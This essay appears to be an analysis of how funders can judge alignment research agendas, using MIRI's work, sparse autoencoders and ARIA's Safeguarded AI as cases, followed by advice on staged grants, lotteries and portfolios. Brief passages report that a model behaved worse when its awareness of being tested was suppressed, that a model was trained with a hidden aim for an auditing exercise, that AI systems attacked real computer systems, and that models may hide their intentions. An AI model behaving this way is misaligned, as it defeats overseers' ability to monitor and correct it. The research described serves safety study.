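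The commenter's view did not prevail. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers were still sceptical. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere.

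Was one review enough to justify this? With the figures above, a good review from a single outsider chosen at random would raise a 40% estimate to 73%. But a funder who keeps looking for an enthusiast will probably find one. If Open Philanthropy had consulted ten such people, the chance of at least one good review would have been 89% for a healthy agenda and 40% for a stagnant one. That is a ratio of 2.2, which raises the estimate to 60%. The review was still real evidence, particularly since it concerned the one result that outside reviewers had not seen in 2016. (The lost bet says nothing about whether the enthusiast was right, because it was about the funder's opinion.)

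The larger problem was that MIRI was changing its research. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on what MIRI (2024) later described as a new, engineering-heavy set of projects, which aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than standard machine learning systems. MIRI kept most of this work private. The admired result came from agent foundations, but the grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on the new projects.

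Funding kept growing even though outsiders could see less. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019. In April, MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant yet, $7.7 million over two years. Together with an earlier award, this would cover about 60% of MIRI's expected budget, although Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it usually avoided providing more than half. A committee set the size of both grants by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

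Eight months after that announcement, Soares wrote that the private research had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The research stopped partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

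In December 2019, MIRI publicly reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with its concrete results. A funder who read that had good reason to ask for a private look at the research before committing $7.7 million. Open Philanthropy knew this could be done, because Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction while it was still secret. Open Philanthropy mentioned no such review in its public explanation of the 2020 grant, though committee members may have known more than it published.

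### What the 2016 review got right

The reviewers in 2016 assessed a different research programme from the one judged in 2020, so the 2020 verdict does not prove them right. MIRI continued some work on agent foundations after 2017 and never announced that this work had failed. In 2020 it was still publishing new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and their reasoning.

The advisers' judgement about relevance has held up best. Deep learning produced the powerful systems of the 2020s, and no leading developer is known to rely on agent foundations to align its models. In June 2024 MIRI's agent foundations team left to work independently. According to MIRI, its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, had themselves become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

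The reviewers' judgement of progress is harder to assess. One goal that Soares set, and called very ambitious, was to develop a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. A naturalised version would describe an agent that is part of that world. MIRI's 2020 update reported no such theory, which supports the reviewers' judgement.

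However, later papers did use earlier results. The conflict between two methods led to logical induction, and in 2020 a MIRI researcher was still working out what logical induction implies about how a rational agent should change its mind. A funder tracing citations hopes to find this kind of sequence, although almost all of this work came from one small group of researchers. Agent foundations in 2016 looks slow and isolated, but not quite stagnant.

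Nobody can say what agent foundations research would have achieved with the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy decided against giving. MIRI did receive more money later, but it focused mainly on other work. Its leaders gave up hope that agent foundations would deliver in time, but they didn't find that the approach was wrong. If governments slowed AI development by 20 years, the case for funding it would be much stronger.

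Overall, the 2016 decision was good because the review was thorough, the verdict was suitably uncertain and the grant was small. The later decisions are harder to defend on the public evidence, because the grants grew while the signals disappeared.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a word, its activity at each stage is a list of thousands of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Researchers want to tell from this list what the model is representing. Looking at one neuron at a time doesn't work well. In a small model that Anthropic studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each one as a pattern across many neurons.

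A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those patterns. It approximates the list of activity, x, as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern across the neurons, and each f is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually many more features than neurons. In the basic version, training adjusts the patterns and weights to minimise

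(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. After training, only a few features are active on any given word, which is why the method is called sparse. People or another AI model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it, with a label such as "legal language".

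If this worked well enough, an overseer might notice a feature for deception becoming active while a model gave a reassuring answer. But the formula doesn't reward features for matching human concepts or being useful to an overseer, so researchers had to test for both.

### The enthusiasm of 2023 and 2024

In an early paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. People who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had independently reported similar success with the method a few weeks earlier.

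Researchers then moved to larger models. In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main products. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models for anyone to experiment with.

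A funder who applied the usual signals in December 2024 would have been impressed. The method had many papers and citations, and three leading AI companies were investing in it. Separate teams had found readable features, each new version of the method built on earlier ones, and free tools were bringing in newcomers. Benchmark scores were also improving, as the method reproduced a model's activity more accurately with the same number of active features.

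But those benchmarks measured whether the copies were accurate and the features readable, not whether the features helped anyone do a job better than a simpler method would. Most papers offered examples instead of testing this, with some exceptions. Samuel Marks and colleagues, for instance, used features in a 2024 paper to stop a classifier from relying on gender.

Two warnings were already public. OpenAI reported that when it replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's copy, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features were therefore missing a lot of what GPT-4 was doing. In May 2024 the researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions of what Anthropic's next paper on the method would achieve, then compared them with the published paper. Casper praised the experiments but wrote that the paper had fallen short of expectations, and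 worried that the research might amount to safetywashing. A funder should look for dated predictions like these from informed critics.

### The tests of 2025

In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published *AxBench*, which compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on two tasks. One was to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a text contained a concept, and the other was to steer the model into writing about the concept. For detection, sparse autoencoders did worse than a technique that subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. For steering, none of the methods tested beat asking the model in the prompt. The researchers had a rival method of their own to promote, but they had invented neither of the winning baselines.

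Thomas Heap and colleagues questioned the benchmark that had made features look good. They applied sparse autoencoders to models that had random settings and so had learned nothing. An AI model rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A high rating therefore didn't show that the features revealed anything a model had learned.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested the method on a safety task: recognising harmful requests from a model's internal activity, even when users phrased them in unfamiliar ways. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity with weights fitted to labelled examples. In March 2025, eight months after the team released the free autoencoders, Lewis Smith and colleagues reported that the probe worked very well on the new phrasings and that probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse.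 They gave the research lower priority as a result.

A third comparison, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, covered 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders over ordinary probes. Two of its five authors had also worked on DeepMind's tests, so the two studies are not fully independent. *AxBench* came from a separate group and had similar results.

The baseline question would have helped a funder most. Somebody with no technical training could have asked in 2024 whether sparse autoencoders had beaten the simplest alternative on a task that mattered, and the answer would have been "rarely". That would have been a reason to fund the comparison a year earlier, but not to stop funding the work, because researchers had only recently applied the method to large models.

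### Two companies change direction

In December 2025 DeepMind's team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that over the past year they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They would now choose problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, favour those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and judge their progress by experiment.

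Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His first example was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test to see whether it would behave worse, and in some tests it did. They answered an important safety question without a complete account of how the model works.

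Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into readable components, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now concentrated on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to that difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers may need to inspect their internal activity. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

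DeepMind had tested sparse autoencoders and found them disappointing on the tasks it cared about. Anthropic changed direction partly because demand for interpretability had grown, so its announcement should not count as a second verdict against the method.

Other interpretability tools are already in use. The probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders help catch misuse of Gemini in Google's products, as János Kramár and colleagues reported in January 2026. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, a method it calls natural language autoencoders. Lindsey reported that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A funder who concluded in 2025 that interpretability had failed would have been wrong.

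### The case for sparse autoencoders

Defenders of the method have made two good replies to the negative results. One is that the tests used it badly. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out in May 2025 that some features respond when a concept appears in a model's input but have little effect on whether the model writes about it. When they selected features for their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled examples.

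The other reply is that the tests used the wrong task. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher must already know to look for them and have examples. In June 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Some evidence supports this. When researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it, three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. Reading the training data also helped, so the exercise does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

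Researchers still use the method. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool" and proposed a new version. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's 2025 work includes two papers on circuit tracing, which uses a closely related method to follow the steps a model takes towards an answer.

In hindsight, the agenda therefore looks healthier than its reputation. Researchers built on each other's results, independent teams ran hard tests, and two large companies changed their practice. Researchers have not so far achieved the original goal, a readable list of everything a model represents. A funder who saw good signals in 2024 would have been right to conclude that the research community was functioning, but wrong to infer that the tool would soon make AI safer.

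### The signals side by side

Agent foundations and MIRI's later private research need separate columns, because the signals for each were very different.

| | Agent foundations, September 2016 | MIRI's private research, April 2020 | Sparse autoencoders, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | About ten papers between January 2015 and March 2016 | Very few, by choice | Many, and widely cited |
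| Later work uses earlier results | Yes, but nearly all inside MIRI | Not visible | Yes, across several organisations |
| Benchmarks | None, as expected for theory | None public | Improving, but few comparisons with simple baselines |
| Expert opinion | Mostly unimpressed, with one adviser more hopeful | A committee supported a larger grant | Strong support from companies that were doing the work themselves |
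| Forecasts | MIRI expected lukewarm reviews and set itself an ambitious goal for 2020 | None public | A critic's predictions proved too optimistic |
| Independent teams | Few | None visible | Several |
| Insiders' public doubts | MIRI said the papers were weak on their own | MIRI was disappointed with its concrete results | Some limitations reported in the papers |
| What followed | Logical induction won praise, but MIRI's leaders lost hope of results in time | MIRI said eight months later that it had largely failed | Simpler methods won most practical tests in 2025, and the tool found narrower uses |

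Publications and independent teams distinguished the busy agenda from the isolated ones but did not show which method would be useful. Experts' views on relevance were informative in 2016. For sparse autoencoders, the missing baselines were a better warning than anything experts said in public. Insiders' doubts in 2020 deserved more attention than they seem to have received.

Two agendas chosen in hindsight cannot give error rates for any of these signals. A signal that is right only 22% of the time would still be right about both agendas about once in 20 tries. Both agendas are also famous disappointments, at least in part, so they can show that a signal appeared before a disappointment but not how often it appears before a success. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the warnings that came true. Casper's predictions stand out now because simpler methods later did better, and critics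 of other agendas have surely made wrong predictions that nobody remembers.

Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Arb Research has published a review of the field's agendas in each of the past three years. One group could score the signals for 80 agendas drawn from the earlier reviews, using only what was public at the time. A second group could judge how each agenda turned out, without seeing those scores. If half proved healthy and a signal appeared in 70% of those 40, the margin of error on that figure would be about 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it would be the first such estimate for alignment based on data.

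## Funding while still in doubt

Nobody has measured those error rates yet, and a team that will soon run out of money can't wait for the study. Funders will often have to decide when they think an agenda has about a 40% chance of being healthy. They can limit the harm from a mistake, mainly through the terms of the grant agreement.

### Conditions written before the money goes out

A useful agreement states what the agenda's leaders expect to show and by when, what result would make them abandon the agenda, and who will judge the results. George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA in the mid-1970s, asked anyone proposing a project a list of questions. DARPA still uses the list, now called the Heilmeier catechism.

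- What are you trying to do? Answer without jargon.
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final exams?

A layperson can follow a good answer to any of Heilmeier's questions. Teams tend to be vague about the mid-term and final "exams" that would show whether their project is succeeding. Heilmeier did not ask what a team would do if it failed one, so a funder should add that question.

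Suppose a team working on AI debate offers this condition: "By March 2028 we will have substantially advanced the understanding of debate, and we will reassess if the approach no longer looks promising." This condition is empty because a stagnant team could meet it by writing almost anything, and only the team decides whether the approach still looks promising.

A good condition might read: "By March 2028, judges who watch a debate will answer new medical questions correctly at least ten percentage points more often than judges advised by a single AI that may be lying. An outside lab, named here, will run the test on 400 questions per group. If the gain is under three points, we will stop work on this form of debate." The agreement should also cover a result between three and ten points, perhaps with a small payment for one more attempt.

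The ten-point figure matters because of an argument the psychologist Paul Meehl made in *Theoretical risks and tabular asterisks* (1978). He complained that theories in areas such as clinical and social psychology fade away as people lose interest, without being refuted or confirmed. He partly blamed the practice of testing only whether an effect differs from zero. Nearly everything in psychology is slightly related to everything else, so with enough data such a test will find a difference whether or not the theory is right.

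Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory earns credit by predicting something that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false. Einstein's theory of gravity earned credit this way in 1919. It predicted that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (*Heads I win, tails you lose*, 2015), about twice as much as Newton's physics predicted, and astronomers could check this during an eclipse. The debate team's prediction is much looser, but it still carries some risk. If debate did nothing, chance would produce some gain about half the time, but a ten-point gain less than 1% of the time.

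Not every statistician wants decisive tests of this kind. *Ok, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl* (2026) recommends building the best model available, knowing it is imperfect, and improving it through small falsifications at every step. This describes most alignment research better than the eclipse does. A funder can allow for this way of working by asking each quarter for a few small predictions and a list of those that failed, while tying the money to one or two larger predictions.

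The judge should be someone other than the grantmaker who recommended the agenda. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play executives deciding how much of a $20 million budget to give a company division that had done badly. Students who had chosen that division themselves in an earlier round gave it about $13 million, while those told that someone else had chosen it gave about $9 million.

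### A change of direction or a moved goal

Good researchers change their plans, so a funder who punished every change would mostly punish learning. Meehl accepted that scientists may defend a theory after a failed prediction, but only if it has already earned credit from risky successes. As *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains, the adjustments must also not be ad hoc. (Lakatos drew much the same line between progressive and degenerating programmes.)

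Suppose the debate team gains only two points and blames the judges for knowing too little medicine to follow the arguments. The funder can ask whether the team would have raised this objection if the gain had been twelve points. If not, it is probably an excuse. The team can still rescue the idea by recording the original prediction as a failure, predicting that judges with medical training will gain ten points, and agreeing to a new test. If it says instead that debate's real value was always in making disagreements easier to understand, it has changed its goal.

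Funders can also learn from when a team changes its target. A team that proposes a new target before it sees the result has no failure to hide, although it may be able to predict the result.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a harder case. Its original idea was that an AI system should control something like a power grid only after a simple, trusted program had checked a mathematical proof that the system would stay within agreed safety limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, set each of its three parts against a claim that it was meant to disprove:

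- that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world
- that AI systems trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically
- that nobody would use them even if they could

Dalrymple, who directed the programme, also specified that groups building applications would evaluate the machine learning work. In the theory part, success would depend largely on how much researchers had built on each other's work, which is close to what tracing citations measures.

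For the machine learning part, ARIA planned a single £18 million grant. It funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The deadline for the final round was 1 October (ARIA, 2025). By late November, ARIA had cancelled the grant without choosing anyone.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. A team dedicated to developing them therefore seemed much less valuable, and Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably select nobody. When a colleague asked "What if we just stop it right now?", Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. ARIA later shifted its focus to cybersecurity and also dropped a planned second round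 of applications work, though it let existing projects finish.

Much of this looks like a reasoned change. The trigger came from outside the programme, and anyone could check it because the evaluator METR had published measurements of the same trend. ARIA kept the original thesis online and moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave a further reason: timely international agreement on such safeguards had become less likely.

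But faster AI progress did not test any of the three claims. ARIA wrote that this progress had falsified a different hypothesis, that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The goal also became vaguer. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants "credible proof points" before it ends in late 2027, and expects the most important applications to come later. If ARIA had written down in 2024 how capable general-purpose models would have to become before it cancelled the grant, outsiders could have checked the decision, and some teams might have avoided the work of applying.

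### Paying in stages

Staged funding is money released in parts, each depending on conditions agreed in advance. Suppose researchers ask for $10 million for an agenda that has a 40% chance of being healthy. If the funder pays it all at once, the expected amount spent on stagnant work is $6 million.

The funder could instead pay $2 million now and the other $8 million only if the agenda passes a check. Suppose 80% of healthy agendas would pass, and 30% of stagnant ones. The expected spending on stagnant work is then

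0.6 × $2 million + 0.6 × 0.3 × $8 million = $2.64 million

The price is a 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% chance of wrongly ending a healthy agenda.

| | All at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending on stagnant work | $6.00 million | $2.64 million |
| Expected spending on healthy work | $4.00 million | $3.36 million |
| Expected money left for other agendas | $0 | $4.00 million |
| Chance of wrongly ending a healthy agenda | 0% | 8% |

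Half of such agendas would pass. Passing raises the chance that an agenda is healthy from 40% to 64%, and failing lowers it to 16%.

The benefit depends on the quality of the check. If 70% of stagnant agendas could pass, expected spending on stagnant work would rise to $4.56 million, while the risk of ending a healthy agenda would still be 8%. Conditions such as "publish two papers" are probably about this easy for stagnant agendas to meet. It can be worth spending some of the first $2 million on a better check, such as an independent replication.

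### When AI advances faster than the checks

Staging grants takes time, and many funders think they have little of it. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also describes staff time as the main limit on its impact, and each check on a grantee uses some of that time. 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money by years.

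The example above gives a rough idea of how long a funder can wait. Paying all at once puts an expected $4 million into healthy work. Staging the payments puts in an expected $3.36 million, plus another $1.6 million if the funder gives the leftover $4 million to other agendas with the same 40% chance of being healthy. The total is $4.96 million, but $4.16 million of it arrives after the check. Staging therefore stops being better if the wait reduces the value of the later money by about 23%.

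The funder can wait about 14 months if research loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay, but only four and a half months if it loses half. Both limits are too strict, because a team will not spend a $10 million grant all at once.

A funder can also avoid most of the delay by having the check done while the team is still spending the first payment. In the agreement, the funder can commit the remaining $8 million in advance, so that the team can make conditional job offers, and promise to release it automatically if the judge misses the deadline.

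Stages can be very short when failure is easy to see. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity projects offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each and divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building software and proving that it is secure. Another team, which must come from a different organisation, then attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. ARIA chose short cycles because nobody knows how much AI will be able to prove a year from now. Agent foundations research would be hard to fit into eight weeks, since good mathematicians can work on a conjecture for much longer than that without resolving it.

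### The Resolution grant

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is the largest recent example of staged funding in alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that the grant was announced in July 2026, about a month after Resolution was founded. According to Resolution, $108 million is unconditional, so only the $52 million tied to hiring and computing needs is staged.

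Those conditions stop money from sitting idle in an organisation that cannot use it yet. Meeting them is weak evidence about the research, because a well-funded stagnant organisation could also hire people and use its full computing capacity. The announcement mentions no condition that depends on results, although Coefficient may have agreed to some privately.

There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. In its launch post, Resolution describes its work as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and says it plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Research directors will be largely free to choose their own direction. Experienced researchers may be reluctant to leave secure jobs for an organisation that could lose its funding after one bad test. Resolution can also move money between bets without asking Coefficient.

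The more important check may come when Resolution asks for more money. It hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if it can show that it is successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. Future donors would do well to ask now what evidence would show this. Resolution also plans to publish any evidence it finds that alignment is hard. This is admirable, but it means that both good and bad results could count as success. A proof that a method cannot work is a real finding, and so is an experiment in which it fails for a reason the team predicted, but three years without progress would not be.

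*Resolution* says that a method like debate is useless if honest play would be stable but practical training never gets models to play honestly. That obstacle could become a condition for abandoning the method. A donor could ask debate researchers how many training runs would have to fail, and with what size of model, before they gave up.

### Portfolios

Funders can also protect themselves by backing several agendas. With $60 million, a funder could pay for six $10 million agendas in full and expect 2.4 of them to be healthy. For the same expected cost, it could start ten in stages. The first payments would total $20 million. On average, five agendas would then pass the check and share the other $40 million, and 3.2 of those five would be healthy.

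The total cost is less predictable, because it would be $76 million if seven teams passed. The funder should either hold a reserve or tell teams from the start that passing makes them eligible for more money but doesn't guarantee it.

Ten agendas are also less diverse than they look if they share an assumption. If all ten rely on reading what models write in their reasoning, discovering that models can hide their intentions could undermine all of them. Resolution's bets will share a leader and probably much of their software. Resolution makes a similar criticism of AI companies, whose safety research it thinks has narrowed to too few bets. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and describes its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

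The Alignment Project has spread its money across 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million and sometimes more. Funding many projects is a sensible way to find new agendas, and simulations of research communities also support keeping several approaches going for a while. But it will leave some projects too small to train or test large AI models, so the funder needs a plan for expanding the best ones.

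### Drawing lots

Reviewers can usually identify the weakest proposals and sometimes an outstanding one, but they are poor at ranking those in between. In a partial lottery, the funder rejects the weakest proposals, funds any outstanding ones, and draws lots among the rest.

The middle group can be large. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) reanalysed Australian panel members' scores for 2,705 medical research proposals. They estimated that if the panel's membership varied, 9% of proposals would always win funding, 61% never would, and 29% sometimes would.

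New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not, but they were almost evenly split on using it for other types of grant. The Volkswagen Foundation and the Swiss National Science Foundation have also used lotteries. The British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022 and reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners than in earlier years, though other changes may explain some of the difference.

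None of these trials seems to have shown whether lotteries select better or worse research than panels do. The strongest advantage of lotteries may be what a funder can learn from them. If 12 similar proposals compete for five grants and a lottery picks the winners, any later difference between winners and losers is due either to the money or to luck. With enough rounds, the funder could learn how much its grants achieve, which it can't learn by comparing the proposals it liked with the ones it didn't.

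A lottery makes sense for small grants to new agendas, but it is a bad way to allocate $50 million. Before anyone knows who would benefit from a lottery, reviewers should also agree on which proposals they cannot rank against each other.

### Keeping unpopular lines alive

After a failed check, the agenda in the staging example still has a 16% chance of being healthy. If the funder ends all its funding, its researchers will find other jobs, and restarting the work later could take years. Keeping two of the researchers on for a year might cost $400,000, or 5% of the $8 million the funder has just saved. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2016 when it gave MIRI a small grant despite lukewarm reviews.

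AI itself has a famous precedent. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now one of the Alignment Project's backers, began supporting a small programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton. Most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI. People remember this case because it succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that were unpopular for good reason.

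This support should therefore stay small. The funder can fix the amount for, say, three years and increase it only if the agenda passes a new test. Otherwise a grant meant to keep an option open can grow each year without new evidence.

Funders with unusual opinions help as well. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who mostly gives less than $50,000 at a time and largely avoids two of the field's most popular research areas, safety evaluations and interpretability. The grantmaker thinks evaluations already get far too much money, and that interpretability may make AI more dangerous before it makes it safer. Both opinions may be wrong, but researchers turned down by larger funders can still apply to someone with different views.

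### What differs for public bodies

A foundation can fund a project on a hunch after one phone call, but a public body usually has to publish its criteria before applications open, apply them equally and give reasons to the people it rejects. These rules make it harder to take a risk on an unusual researcher but easier to use abandonment conditions, because officials can include them in the call for proposals. For instance, ARIA tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme that it may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early.

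Rejected applicants to the US National Institutes of Health can also appeal if they think a reviewer was biased, lacked the right expertise or made a factual error, but not merely because they disagree with the scientific verdict. If a team could appeal against a failed check, the condition should be clear enough for people with no technical knowledge to see whether the team met it. For example, "at least ten percentage points" is harder to dispute than "substantial progress".

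Public officials often cannot promise money beyond the current spending period, and may lose whatever they have not spent by the end of the year. This gives them a reason to approve a doubtful project in the final month. Having an outside reviewer judge the project helps, and so does letting officials carry unspent money over.

The UK Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law and the usual procurement rules so that ARIA could act quickly. Without these exemptions, ARIA probably could not have cancelled the £18 million grant so easily. But outsiders depend on what ARIA chooses to publish, although it published a good deal in this case.

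Governments may also base laws on whether alignment is progressing, for example by pausing the training of more powerful models until alignment research has advanced far enough. An agenda that passes the check in the staging example has a 64% chance of being healthy, which may justify another $8 million but is far too low to justify lifting a pause. Three independent passes would raise the chance to 93%, but 49% of healthy agendas would fail at least one check. Even a healthy agenda may not have produced a method that works on the next generation of models, so such a law would need a separate test of the method.

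The companies waiting for the pause to end would have a strong reason to present capability gains as progress in alignment. The assessors should therefore be independent of those companies, and also of the department that funds the research, which will want its grants to look successful. The assessors will probably disagree about some of the evidence, so the law should state whether the pause continues or lapses when they do.
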